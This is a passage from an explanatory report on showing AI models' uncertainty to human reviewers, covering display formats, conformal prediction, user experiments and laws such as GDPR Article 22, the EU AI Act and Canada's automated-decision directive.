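The participants' technical knowledge varied too much for one explanation to suit them all. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing "so little about AI", did not feel able to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered report that gives everyone a plain assessment and provides technical details on request. They also recommend short expert briefings before important meetings, and formal accreditation of the AI systems.

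Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts reduce a model's many technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combine these into one rating of statistical confidence. The analyst would use this rating to choose both the yardstick term and the wording of the confidence statement. This is simple for the reader, but the same weakness could count twice. If an analyst changes "highly likely" to "likely" because a model is often wrong, and gives low confidence for the same reason, the reader may discount the finding again. The analyst should say in the confidence statement whether the probability already allows for the model's errors.

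The exercise was small, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. They might also ask for less reassurance as they get used to AI.

Hughes and colleagues called for guidance on how to describe the limits of AI and when to mention that analysts had used it. In the UK government's *Alan Turing Institute* announcement of April 2024, the deputy prime minister promised to consider the findings carefully. The government's March 2025 guidance on uncertainty does not mention AI. In the United States, Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, found it unclear how analysts respond to uncertainty reported with an AI model's output. They had designed, but not yet carried out, an interview study to find out.

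### What percentages leave out

Some professionals object that the uncertainties that matter most to them cannot be expressed as a percentage. *Beyond Quantification* makes this argument about language models in medicine, teaching and law. One of its examples is a doctor wondering whether to record possible domestic abuse in a patient's notes. The paper proposes that the members of each profession work out together how AI systems should express such doubts, instead of leaving this to an algorithm.

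The objection is right about part of the doctor's problem. Whether the patient is being abused is a question of fact, and the doctor could give a rough probability. But the doctor must also decide how to weigh the patient's privacy against the protection a record might provide, which is a question of values. If a report gives only the probability, the doctor may overlook this harder question.

Some factual uncertainties are also too poorly understood to quantify honestly. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit warns against giving a range that omits a large known uncertainty, and says it may be better to give no figure if the analyst can quantify very little. A number can look like a probability without being one. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) points out that a medical model's score of 0.82 does not necessarily mean an 82% chance. A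 doctor can call the score a probability only if the outcome, period and group of patients are defined and there is evidence that the scores are calibrated.

The analyst still has reason to report the available figures, because readers will otherwise make up their own. The analyst can give a probability for the factual question and describe the rest in words. *A Relational Framework* suggests linking each open question to an agreed response, a person responsible for it, and a date or event that will prompt a review. This works whether or not anyone can put a number on the question.

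The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) notes that officials often ask whether a food is safe, not how likely it is to be safe. EFSA says that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. Once somebody has defined that level, scientists can answer yes or no without qualification.

### A model report

The forecaster's report on the warehouse could fit on one page. The figures are made up.

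| Part | What the forecaster writes at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the river rise above 4.2 metres at the town bridge, the height at which the warehouse floods, before 6 a.m.? |
| Estimate | Likely (about 65%). There is a 35% chance that it will stay below that height. |
| Range | The highest level will probably be between 3.9 and 4.8 metres, with a 20% chance that it falls outside this range. |
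| Confidence | Low. One reading could change the estimate a great deal. |
| Weakest data | The upstream gauge failed at 2 p.m. The model has been estimating the level there from rainfall. |
| What would change the estimate | An engineer will read the level by hand by 8 p.m. A high reading would raise the chance of flooding to about 90%, and a low one would reduce it to about 15%. |
| When action pays | Moving the stock costs £20,000 and would save £50,000 in a flood, so it pays above 40%. |
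| Next step | Wait for the reading. If it has not arrived by 9 p.m., the emergency manager should order the move, which takes four hours. |

The range and the probability are useful for different decisions. The manager needs the probability to decide about the stock, while an engineer could use the range to decide how high to stack sandbags.

Caveats often disappear as a report passes from one official to the next, until only the central estimate is left. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises analysts to ask to see later versions before release. A forecaster can also put the essentials in one sentence that is hard to shorten: "Flooding is likely (about 65%), but wait for the 8 p.m. reading before moving the stock."

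## Showing a model's uncertainty case by case

A town's emergency manager can spend several minutes reading about one flood, but a bank clerk who decides 200 cases a day has a few seconds for each and sees only what the screen shows beside the model's output. There are six common ways to show the model's uncertainty.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| percentage | "3% chance of fraud" | whether 3% is high enough to act on |
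| three colours | an amber light | the difference between one amber case and another |
| set of possible answers | "eczema or skin cancer" | which answer is more likely |
| dot display | 20 dots spread over the times when a bus might arrive | what it costs to be early or late |
| hedged wording | "I think this is right, but I'm not certain" | how uncertain the model is |
| marked passages | doubtful words or claims shaded red | why they are doubtful and how to check them |

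### Confidence that separates right from wrong

None of these displays can help much if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. One way to measure this is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one has higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. This differs from calibration. The model described earlier that gave every answer 80% was perfectly calibrated but would score only 50%.

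In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this matters to people who take a model's advice. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answers. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 rounds.

| AI's accuracy | How often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
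|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but people who worked with the one whose confidence was most informative ended up 11 points more accurate than people who worked with the one whose confidence was least informative. The fifth AI was less accurate than the other four, but people did as well with it as with the best of them.

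Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a person working alone is right 55% of the time. If the AI's confidence is uninformative, the person does best by always following the AI, which is right 66% of the time. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, the person can accept the 66% that are right and work out the other 34% alone, which gives about 85% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55). With the less accurate AI, the same approach gives about 80%. This approach works only if the person has some skill at the task. Someone who can only guess should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

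Participants saw the right answer after every round, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. Many reviewers get much less feedback and might take longer to learn when to trust the AI. Even so, an organisation choosing a model to advise its staff should compare both the accuracy of each candidate model and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Percentages and colours

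A percentage is the most exact of the short displays, but people disagree about what it means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took "85% confident" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer and that they didn't need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

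A display can prevent some of this confusion by stating a frequency, such as "about 85 in 100 answers with this score are right". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin-cancer screening experiment in which frequencies helped people judge when to rely on a model.

Colours are quicker to read than exact probabilities and may be almost as useful. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who saw one of three signals did as well as people who saw the AI's full probability. One likely reason is that people make little use of fine distinctions. The radiologists who saw exact probabilities, for instance, moved their own estimates only about 18% of the way towards them.

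A colour can still leave out detail that a reviewer needs. Suppose the bank shows an amber light for every transfer in its review band, from 0.68% to 12%. A clerk phones two customers, and each gives an explanation that divides the odds of fraud by five. If the first transfer had a score of 2%, its chance of fraud falls to about 0.4%, so the bank should release it. If the second had a score of 11%, its chance of fraud is still about 2.4%, above the 2% threshold, so the bank should block it. A clerk who saw only two amber lights couldn't tell these cases apart. Exact figures are therefore most useful to reviewers who have private information to combine with them.

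The cut-offs between colours should depend on the costs of error. With the costs used earlier, a score of 3% would be amber on a £980 transfer but green on a £98 one, because the bank should release the smaller transfer without a review.

### Conformal prediction

When there are many possible answers, a model can list all the plausible ones. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long this list should be. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its most common version, which works with any model and needs only a set of past cases not used to train the model.

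Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin patches into eczema, psoriasis, ringworm and skin cancer. A clinic wants a list that contains the true diagnosis at least 80% of the time.

1. **Score past cases.** Take nine past photographs with known diagnoses. Each one's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. In order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
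2. **Take a quantile.** Multiply the desired coverage by the number of past cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, 0.70.
3. **List every answer that passes.** For a new photograph, the model gives eczema 55%, skin cancer 32%, psoriasis 8% and ringworm 5%. Their scores are 0.45, 0.68, 0.92 and 0.95. Only the first two are no higher than 0.70, so the doctor sees "eczema or skin cancer".

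In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th-smallest score, where

*k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up

If the model had given eczema 90%, the list would have contained only eczema. A longer list usually means the model is less sure. With this simple score, however, the list is empty if no diagnosis reaches 30%. Some developers therefore use a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis downwards.

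If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. So it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The 80% is an average over many patients, not the chance that this particular patient has eczema or skin cancer, which the model estimates at 87%. Hullman and colleagues note that some medical papers wrongly describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

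The lists can also miss the true diagnosis more often for one group than they do on average. If 80% of the photographs show light skin, the lists could contain the true diagnosis for 87.5% of those photographs and only 50% of the rest, and the overall figure would still be 80%. Some versions of the method guarantee coverage for each group the developer names in advance, but they need more data.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past cases the clinic could have used. For any one set, the true long-run rate will typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points if the set has nine cases, and by just over one point if it has 1,000. The guarantee no longer holds if a new clinic starts sending blurrier photographs, because the old scores don't describe the new cases.

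### Whether the lists help people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists in a preregistered randomised trial. The researchers recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object after seeing it for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal lists to contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three did.

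People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal lists improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations over having no help. People classified names faster with the lists, but in the emotion task the group without help was fastest.

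Most of the benefit came from lists with only one answer. The conformal lists were shorter on average, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers. A reader who sees a single answer learns that it is probably correct and that the model's confidence is fairly high. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with lists averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the people it was helping. The model got 67.2% of the emotions right, eight percentage points more than people with conformal lists. An organisation whose only aim was accuracy should have automated those two tasks. The trial didn't compare the lists with a single answer shown with a percentage, so it can't show which is better.

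Participants in the emotion task read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the list. This wording presents an average as though it applied to each list. It may have done little harm here, because people chose an answer from the list at about the stated rate, but it could seriously mislead a doctor treating a group of patients for whom coverage is poor.

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that nobody has defined the best way to use such a list. If a doctor has a calibrated probability and knows the costs of each error, one action has the lowest expected cost. A list gives no indication of which answer is more likely, so sensible doctors can use it in different ways. Suppose three doctors see "eczema or skin cancer":

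- One treats the two as equally likely and puts the chance of cancer at 50%.
- Another knows that eczema is 50 times as common at this clinic and puts the chance of cancer at under 2%.
- The third estimates no probability and orders a biopsy, because missing a cancer would be the worst outcome.

The list left out the model's own figure of 32%. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the third doctor's approach is best for someone who knows only the list and its coverage and wants to limit the worst-case loss. This approach may suit a clinic deciding about biopsies, but it would be expensive for a bank, which can't block every transfer that might be fraudulent.

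They do not conclude that organisations should avoid lists, since people don't use probabilities perfectly either. A list can save a busy doctor from considering hundreds of conditions. A doctor can also make a diagnosis first and then check whether it is on the list. But a developer needs to know which use the doctor has in mind before choosing the list's coverage and length.

### Dots for times and amounts

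Forecasts of a quantity, such as when a bus will arrive or how many nurses a ward will need, are usually shown as a single figure or a range. Rollwagen and colleagues built a scheduling tool that forecast a hospital ward's need for nurses over the next 30 days and showed 95% ranges around the forecasts. Nurses and shift planners who tried it often misread the ranges, and were less confident in their decisions when they saw them. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not if it comes from misunderstanding the display.

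A range also leaves out the probability the planner needs to know. If a ward will probably need between six and ten nurses, a planner who has rostered eight can't tell from the range how likely a shortage is.

A dot display lets people find such probabilities by counting. To make one with 20 dots, the software divides the forecast into 20 equally likely parts and draws a dot for each. If two of the 20 dots for a bus fall before 8:07, a passenger who reaches the stop then has a 10% chance of having missed it.

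In 2016 Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced these dot displays for bus arrivals on small phone screens and asked people to estimate probabilities from them. When people saw dots instead of a smooth curve, their estimates were about 1.15 times as consistent, and they were more confident in those estimates.

Reading a probability correctly doesn't ensure a good decision, so in 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues paid people according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus. People who saw a display of 50 dots earned on average 97% of what the best possible choices would have earned, five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. The results of those who saw the dots also varied less from one decision to the next. A curve of cumulative probability did nearly as well. Written statements of uncertainty did worse, and how well they worked depended on which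 probability they gave.

The passengers made the same kind of decision repeatedly, and could count the dots on either side of a specific time. A shift planner has a similar problem, but with a number of nurses instead of a time, so dots would be worth trying on the ward. They would be less useful for a single yes-or-no question, because a percentage already gives the whole forecast.

### Doubts about a language model's text

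A language model's answer may contain ten claims, only one of them wrong, and a single percentage for the whole answer does not show which one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared showing uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step in the reasoning and for each word. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of three groups saw one of these displays, and a fourth saw no uncertainty.

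None of the displays made people more accurate. People were right 66% of the time with no uncertainty shown and between 62% and 65% of the time with it, and the differences could be due to chance. But the displays did change people's behaviour. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67%. Those who saw a figure for each step checked less themselves. They clicked on the AI's links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%.

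The extra detail may have looked like a substitute for checking. Shaded words have another weakness. The shading came from the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, which measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so level of detail may not fully explain the differences.

Ordinary users may barely respond to a confidence label on a chatbot's answer. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with one of five kinds of indicator or none. The indicators included the words "high" or "low" confidence, a confidence level of 85% or 30%, and icons for the sources. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw signs of high confidence rated the reply's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and those who saw signs of low confidence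 rated it at 3.62. The kind of indicator had small effects on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right.

In this experiment, people adjusted little when a chatbot showed low confidence. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the reply was correct, so the experiment can't show whether a reliable indicator would help.

Hedged wording had larger effects in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026). In their puzzle, a person who can see the finished pattern but not the pieces tells an AI which piece to place. An instruction such as "the pink piece" may fit several. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

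| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| the AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| the message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| the same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| the same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| the original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often repeated the instruction, and it sounded equally sure either way. An exact description of the piece, such as "a blue spiral", let people notice when it was not the one they had asked for. Such descriptions required no estimate of uncertainty, and they resemble the status displays that helped pilots more than commands did.

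Well-placed hedges made people accept wrong moves even less often, at about the same rate as people who could see the board. They also made the AI sound less confident, at 59 out of 100 instead of 86. But the researchers placed the hedges by looking up the right answers, which a real system can't do.

When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty instead, the benefit largely disappeared. About 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. For the right moves that it hedged, people's acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people correctly accepted or refused a move about 54% of the time with these hedges, and about 56% with the description alone.

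Poelitz and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found some of the same weaknesses. All three models became less certain when the instructions were vaguer. But adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% with little change in the models' stated uncertainty, because they tended to settle on one wrong piece almost as confidently as on the right one. A fraud model could fail in the same way if a thief's payment closely imitates a genuine one.

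For long answers, a display can also help people decide what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups the doubtful parts of a text, puts the most important first, explains what may be wrong with each and suggests what to do. In a test, 18 people with limited time checked more efficiently with the tool than with confidence marks alone, and found the work less demanding. The test was small, but the tool addresses a problem that shading leaves unsolved, since a reader with five minutes and 20 phrases shaded red still has to choose which to check.

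### What to show, and when to leave it out

For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who has information the model lacks should see a percentage, what it means and the threshold for acting. A clerk might read "about 3 in 100 transfers like this are fraudulent; block above 2 in 100 unless you learn something new". If the reviewer only needs to sort cases quickly into a few kinds of action, three colours are probably enough.

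When there are many possible answers, the doctor could see a short list with a probability beside each one. This would keep the list's main advantage and also show which answers are more likely, though Cresswell and colleagues did not test the combination. Dots suit a time or an amount when the person has to choose a cut-off, such as when to leave home. For a long text, the most useful display may be a few claims to check, in order of importance, each with a link to its source.

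Showing a model's confidence does harm when that confidence is unrelated to whether the model is right. People then reject good answers with low confidence scores, and may be reassured when other answers carry no warning. If confidence on past cases was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the organisation should not display it. It can still show exactly what the model did, as the descriptions of puzzle pieces did.

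Even an informative score can make a reviewer's judgement worse. Radiologists in the experiment described earlier became less accurate when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, because they counted the same evidence twice. An organisation with this problem can hide mid-range scores. The fact-checkers did almost as well without the score once the AI had handled the statements it classified with high confidence.

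High confidence is the riskiest thing to display because it discourages people from making the check that would catch a mistake. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell most when a chatbot appeared confident but was wrong. An organisation should therefore show "99% sure" only if it has counted how often answers with that label are wrong, and it should keep the link to the source beside the label.

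## Laws and rules that require a human decision

Some laws require a person to be involved in certain decisions regardless of the costs, so an organisation can't always choose what its reviewers do or which cases they see. Most of these laws are based on how much a decision matters to the people it affects, with little regard for how uncertain the data are.

| Rule | When it gives a person a role | Effect of uncertain data |
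|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | the decision has legal or similarly serious effects | none |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | the system has a high-risk use | affects what overseers must understand |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with stricter rules for sensitive data | none |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | the system's impact level is III or IV | small, through the questions that set the level |

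### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

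An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having somebody approve each automated decision. Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that a person or another company acts on. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

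The court did not define "strongly". A low rate of overrides doesn't establish whether reviewers rely strongly on the score, because they may agree with a good model for good reasons. An organisation would have better evidence if it could show what its reviewers considered besides the score, and some cases where that changed the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of how accurate the model is. Other parts of the regulation require organisations to keep personal data accurate, and generally allow a person who disputes a record to have its use restricted while the organisation checks it.

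Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Under the Commission's draft, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council was heading into negotiations with the other EU institutions. The existing Article 22 applies until any changes take effect.

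### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two lists of high-risk systems. One covers particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. The other covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but Article 14 gives no figures for any of these.

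Article 14 generally allows staff to supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions without considering each case, provided they can step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match, whatever its confidence score, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

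These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed high-risk uses
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the listed products
- **2 August 2030** at the latest for high-risk systems that public authorities use, including older ones

A private company's system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies, so a supplier that sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

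The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Organisations preparing for Article 14 therefore have little agreed detail on what effective oversight involves.

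### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026. They generally allow significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected about the decision and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

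Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. In most cases, an organisation no longer needs to meet one of the EU's three exceptions before it automates a decision. A person becomes involved afterwards, when somebody complains. This protects only people who respond, and in Robodebt's 2015 pilots most people did not.

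The stricter test for health data depends on how private the information is. A complete and accurate medical record gets more protection than an incomplete income record, even though the income record is more likely to lead to a wrong decision.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy that binds most federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, even if it only applies simple rules. Before using a system, a department answers about 100 questions about it. The resulting score, a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

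| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | little or none, brief and reversible | the system |
| II | 26% to 50% | moderate, short-term and probably reversible | the system |
| III | 51% to 75% | high, lasting and hard to reverse | a person |
| IV | 76% to 100% | very high and irreversible | a person |

The questions are mainly about stakes, but some are about where the data come from and how the department checks their quality. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system just above the 50% line can therefore drop to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the precautions reduce errors, but the department earns the points for having them in place, whether or not it has measured their effect.

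The Treasury Board revised the Directive in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply.

### A benefit claim with missing payslips

Suppose someone claims an income-tested benefit. The agency has payslips for four of the past twelve months and a total for the whole year. A model trained on past claims gives an 80% chance that the claimant earned too much, and the software refuses the claim.

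In the EU, refusing a benefit has legal effects, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated refusals. The exception for contracts doesn't apply because the claimant has no contract with the agency, and consent is doubtful when someone needs the money. The agency must therefore either find a law that authorises the automated decision or have an official actually decide the claim.

Germany's social code allows a fully automated decision only if nothing about the case gives reason for an official to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. A claim with eight missing payslips would probably need an official. National law can thus require a check for uncertainty in the individual case, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

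The AI Act would also apply, because the model was trained on data and deciding on essential public benefits is a high-risk use. The agency would need trained staff with the power to override the model, and would have to use input data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. The Act would not require those staff to approve each refusal. If the system was in use before December 2027 and its design does not change much, the agency has until August 2030 to comply.

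Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover it.

In Canada, the provinces run most social assistance, so the Directive would apply only to a federal benefit such as Employment Insurance. If the claimant could get the refusal reversed within weeks by sending in payslips, the system might be at Level II and could refuse the claim by itself. If the system also reclaimed years of past payments, it would more likely be at Level III, and an official would have to make the final decision. At either level, the department must check that its data are accurate and up to date, explain the refusal and tell the claimant how to challenge it.

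The duties to check the data and hear from the claimant may help this person more than the right to a human decision, because they can bring in the missing payslips, which an official would also need to decide correctly.

### Checklists based on risk and complexity

Researchers have proposed checklists for decisions that the law leaves open. Ivanov sorts decisions by whether a person is "in the loop" and takes part, "on the loop" and supervises, or "out of the loop". Unlike most of the laws, the typology considers both how uncertain the outcome is and how much harm an error would do. It also has people make the decisions that need high transparency. But the paper is conceptual and gives no numerical cut-offs, so two managers could classify the same decision differently.

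Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity, with three levels of each. They suggest three roles for AI:

- **Autonomous:** the AI acts with little supervision, for example in approving routine requests for time off.
- **Assistive:** the AI and a person share the work, as in inspecting a bridge.
- **Adversarial:** the AI challenges a person's conclusions, as a second opinion does in a difficult diagnosis.

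The framework also allows for what people want. Parents may prefer to read a bedtime story themselves, however well a machine could do it.

The framework's main evidence is a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. These results are a good reason to compare the person's accuracy with the AI's before choosing a role, but the framework's grid leaves out that comparison.

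The framework also gives conflicting advice about uncertain cases. Afroogh and colleagues cite a finding by Tinglong Dai and Shubhranshu Singh that it is sometimes best for doctors to avoid AI with patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is highest. Elsewhere, Afroogh and colleagues write that effective collaboration never justifies leaving AI out entirely. They acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in particular fields.

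### A protocol with numerical cut-offs

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, July 2026), from an AI laboratory of the bank Santander, offers the most exact checklist. It puts a job or task through its tests in order and stops at the first failure.

| Test | Passes if | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from automation | at least 15% | preserve: keep the human role |
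| Loss of know-how that is hard to write down | below 0.70 | preserve |
| Loss of ability to cope with breakdowns | below 0.70 | preserve |
| Exposure to regulation | below 0.70 | hybrid: AI acts, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust and goodwill | below 0.70 | augment: AI helps, a person decides |
| Weighted average of the four risks | below 0.60 | hybrid |

If the task passes every test, the result is "automate". In the paper's examples, typing in invoices passes easily, with a weighted average of 0.10. People keep the job of sorting out software failures because it scores 0.82 for loss of ability to cope with breakdowns. The score is high because there is no manual backup and five other systems depend on the task.

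The benefit claim shows the danger of borrowing these cut-offs. The formula for regulatory exposure is

0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × legal environment + 0.2 × cost of bringing people back

Suppose the agency is in Spain, the law requires human involvement, three bodies audit the work, regulators have punished similar conduct before, and bringing people back would cost €200,000. The legal environment scores the maximum of 1, and the cost scores 0.4. Consequences score 0.44, because much of that score depends on whether the decision is about credit. The total is 0.66, which passes. If the other scores were low, the protocol would recommend automating a decision that legally requires human involvement. A loan decision with the same settings would score 0.88 and fail.

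Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set these weights for banks and say that other sectors need their own. Failing the regulatory test can also lead to the wrong arrangement. The result is "hybrid", in which the AI acts and a person supervises, but a Canadian system at Level III needs a person to make the final decision, a requirement that "augment" would meet.

The laboratory's own staff agreed on the cut-offs in early 2026. They tested four invented examples and found that each cut-off could rise by at least 14% before the result changed. This shows that the examples aren't close calls, but not that 0.70 is the right cut-off. They also chose the 0.60 limit to suit the same four examples. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same task the same scores.

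When the protocol projects its scores into the future, it adds 0.05 a year for regulatory exposure, on the assumption that laws are moving towards mandatory oversight. In 2026, however, the UK's looser rule took effect and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems.

None of the 29 inputs to the scores measures how often the model is wrong or how much of its data is missing. An agency using the protocol for benefit claims would have to add a measure of this, such as the share of wrong refusals among past claims with incomplete records. It could set the cut-off for that measure by weighing the harm from a wrong refusal against the harm from a wrong payment.

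## Testing the arrangement and revising it in use

An arrangement can satisfy the law and pass every checklist yet still produce worse decisions than a simpler one. An organisation can find out whether this is happening only by measuring the results, before launch and for as long as the system is in use.

### Why a trial needs three arms

A trial should measure how well people do alone, the model does alone, and the two do together. If it doesn't test the model alone, a poor arrangement can look like a success. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people did different tasks with advice from an AI that was equally accurate on each.

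| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The middle column shows that the AI should have judged the hotel reviews by itself, while the birds needed both people and the AI. A trial that compared only people with and without the AI would have missed this. It would have found a gain of 14 points for hotel reviews and 9 points for birds, and its organisers might have concluded that the advice was most useful for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

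### What the experiments show on average

To combine experiments that measure different things, such as accuracy and speed, researchers convert each result to a common scale. One such scale, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If clerks' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average accuracy is 5 points higher than the other's.

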